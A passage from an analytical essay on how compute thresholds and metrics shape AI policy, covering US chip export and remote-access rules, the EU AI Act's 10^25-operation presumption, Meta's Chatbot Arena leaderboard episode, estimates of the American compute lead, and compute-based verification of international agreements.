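By then Chinese companies had another route. They could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. (The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this.)

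Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). It is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

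A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and have 7,000 chips while staying under the limit at every site. It could use them to answer customers' questions, because each site can work alone. Connecting them for one large training run would probably put them over the limit. The rule therefore seems likely to restrict training more than inference, and there are early signs that companies are adjusting accordingly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may train at home and run models overseas. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve restricted customers from the rest.

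The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see. This is sensible if the worry is about advanced models, but it means that the rule, unlike the 2022 limits, again depends on what the chips are for.

### The European threshold for models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold for models instead of chips. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

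Legislators wanted a test that a developer could apply before release, but nobody can be sure what a new model can do until people have studied it. Training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability because the models trained with the most compute were generally the most capable. When the EU adopted the law, its threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered GPT-4 and probably few other models. A data centre at the new American limit could perform that many 8-bit operations in 77 days at full speed.

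The threshold has become less accurate in both directions. If methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, as Fogelson and colleagues estimate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model with a tenth of the compute after about 27 months. The presumption would not cover the new model even if it was just as dangerous. Meanwhile, larger budgets and cheaper chips bring more models over the threshold, including some far from the frontier.

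Heavier computing at the time of use causes a different problem, because the law's total leaves out the computing a model does to answer a question. The total includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, so it should also include training a model to reason. But if one customer pays for a hundred attempts at a problem and another pays for one, the first may get much better results from the same model, and no count of training operations can reflect that difference.

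Under the EU AI Act, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself. The threshold therefore works as a presumption that determines who has to make the case, which is much more defensible than using it as a measurement of danger.

There is no well-known case of a developer cutting a training run to stay under 10²⁵ operations, the way Nvidia cut the H20's performance to stay under its limit. This isn't surprising, because Nvidia would have lost the sale by exceeding its limit, while a developer that exceeds the threshold only takes on extra duties, and a smaller run could mean a worse product. The threshold gives the Commission some power in Dahl's sense if developers carry out tests they would otherwise have skipped, but it probably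 does little to change which developers lead.

### Training for the leaderboard

Kitchen warns that improving a metric can become the purpose of a policy. In the Vietnam War, the US Department of Defense under Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead to judge progress, although a higher count did not mean that the United States was closer to its goals.

AI developers had a similar temptation with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which would have put it in second place. But the website had rated an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The downloadable version came about 32nd when the site tested it.

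*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. Private testing can raise a published rating without any tuning. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good models and random error typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average, and the company can publish that one and withdraw the others.

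The votes measured which models people prefer to talk to, which is one way for a model to be better and one that a company selling a chatbot has good reason to care about. The rating is misleading as a measure of general capability, because a friendlier style can raise it without improving the model's programming or mathematics.

This is clear evidence that a measure changes behaviour, but it does little to show that the measure changes power. Meta's higher rating brought it a few days of attention and then embarrassment. Leaderboards could matter more if investors or government buyers relied on them, because a company could then use a misleading score to win investment or contracts.

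### A lead as a reason for policy

American officials have used the country's lead in AI to justify both loosening and tightening export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" when it eased sales of H200 chips to China. In November, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) called the United States the global leader in AI while announcing tighter controls. The 2022 rule had cited China's intention to lead the world in AI by 2030.

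The rules may be consistent. Selling older chips might preserve a lead by earning money for American companies, while letting rivals rent large numbers of newer ones might reduce it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the H200 decision as good for the American technology "ecosystem". But if a lead can justify both looser and tighter controls, the lead alone can't have determined the policy.

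Outside government, IFP made a more precise argument against H200 sales. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales would reduce this advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Where the estimate falls between 21 and 49 depends on whether one rates Nvidia's newest chips by their speed with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. IFP had earlier used TPP to put the advantage at 31 times.

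Expressing the advantage in months makes it look quite different. If the leader's effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year, as Fogelson and colleagues' figures imply, a follower with the same methods and 1/*r* of the leader's compute is log *r* / log 11.4 years behind:

| American compute advantage | Implied lead (months) |
|---|---|
| 49 times | 19 |
| 31 times | 17 |
| 21 times | 15 |
| 6.7 times | 9 |
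| 1.2 times | 1 |

The choice between 4-bit and 8-bit numbers more than doubles the ratio but adds only four months to the lead. Exports would still matter on this measure, since they could shorten the American lead by 6 to 18 months. But the separate IFP estimate that Heffernan reported put the American lead in model capabilities at only about six and a half months. Someone who measured capabilities instead would have seen a much smaller lead to protect, and might have concluded either that controls on chips matter less than controls on copying models or that so small a lead needs even more protection. The choice of measure affects which arguments sound plausible, but it doesn't settle the policy.

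The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 noted that the EU had less data-centre capacity than the United States or China, and so aimed to at least triple it within five to seven years. The cloud study by Hawkins and colleagues suggests a different problem, since the EU hosts many clusters of AI chips but European companies run few. If American companies built most of the new capacity, the EU would improve on the Commission's measure, but European companies would operate a smaller share of the total. The new capacity might still help a hospital that needs nearby computers, but it would do little for a government worried about depending on foreign companies.

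Public statements do not show that the figures caused any of these decisions. Officials may have chosen the policy first and then looked for a suitable number. A stronger case would be one where a revised estimate led a government to change its policy while its aims stayed the same.

### The case for a crude measure

Nvidia's remark about a "clear test" also shows why governments use such measures. Companies and courts can tell whether a chip has a TPP of 4,800. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory has to check the specifications before chips go to China, but a laboratory could not check whether a buyer intends to help the Chinese army. A vaguer rule would be harder to design around, but it would also be harder for officials to enforce and for honest companies to follow.

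CSET points out that chip factories can't easily calculate even TPP from the design files customers send them. The 2023 rule therefore told factories to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Factories can apply this test, though it is a proxy for TPP, which is itself a proxy.

For similar reasons, compute could serve as a unit for agreements between rival governments. Yonadav Shavit proposed one scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough information for inspectors to check that the record matched the training they had declared. Inspectors would also track where chips went, so that a government could not hide a large stock of them. The two sides would have to agree on how many operations a training run could use, but not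 on which of them was more powerful.

Counting chips from a distance would not be enough to verify a limit on computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for the Chinese data centre at Horinger is so imprecise that satellite images could not show whether the site complied with a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sales records have gaps too. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis's data indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, more power than Colossus 2 uses for computing. Inspectors would need access to buildings and chips, which governments might refuse for fear of espionage.

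A fixed limit would also become looser every year. If methods keep improving by a factor of 2.8 a year, in three years a run of 10²⁶ operations will achieve what would take about 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations today. To hold capability steady, the governments would have to lower the limit to about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations by then. They could write a schedule of reductions into the agreement, but nobody knows how fast methods will improve, so they would probably also need a joint body with authority to revise it.
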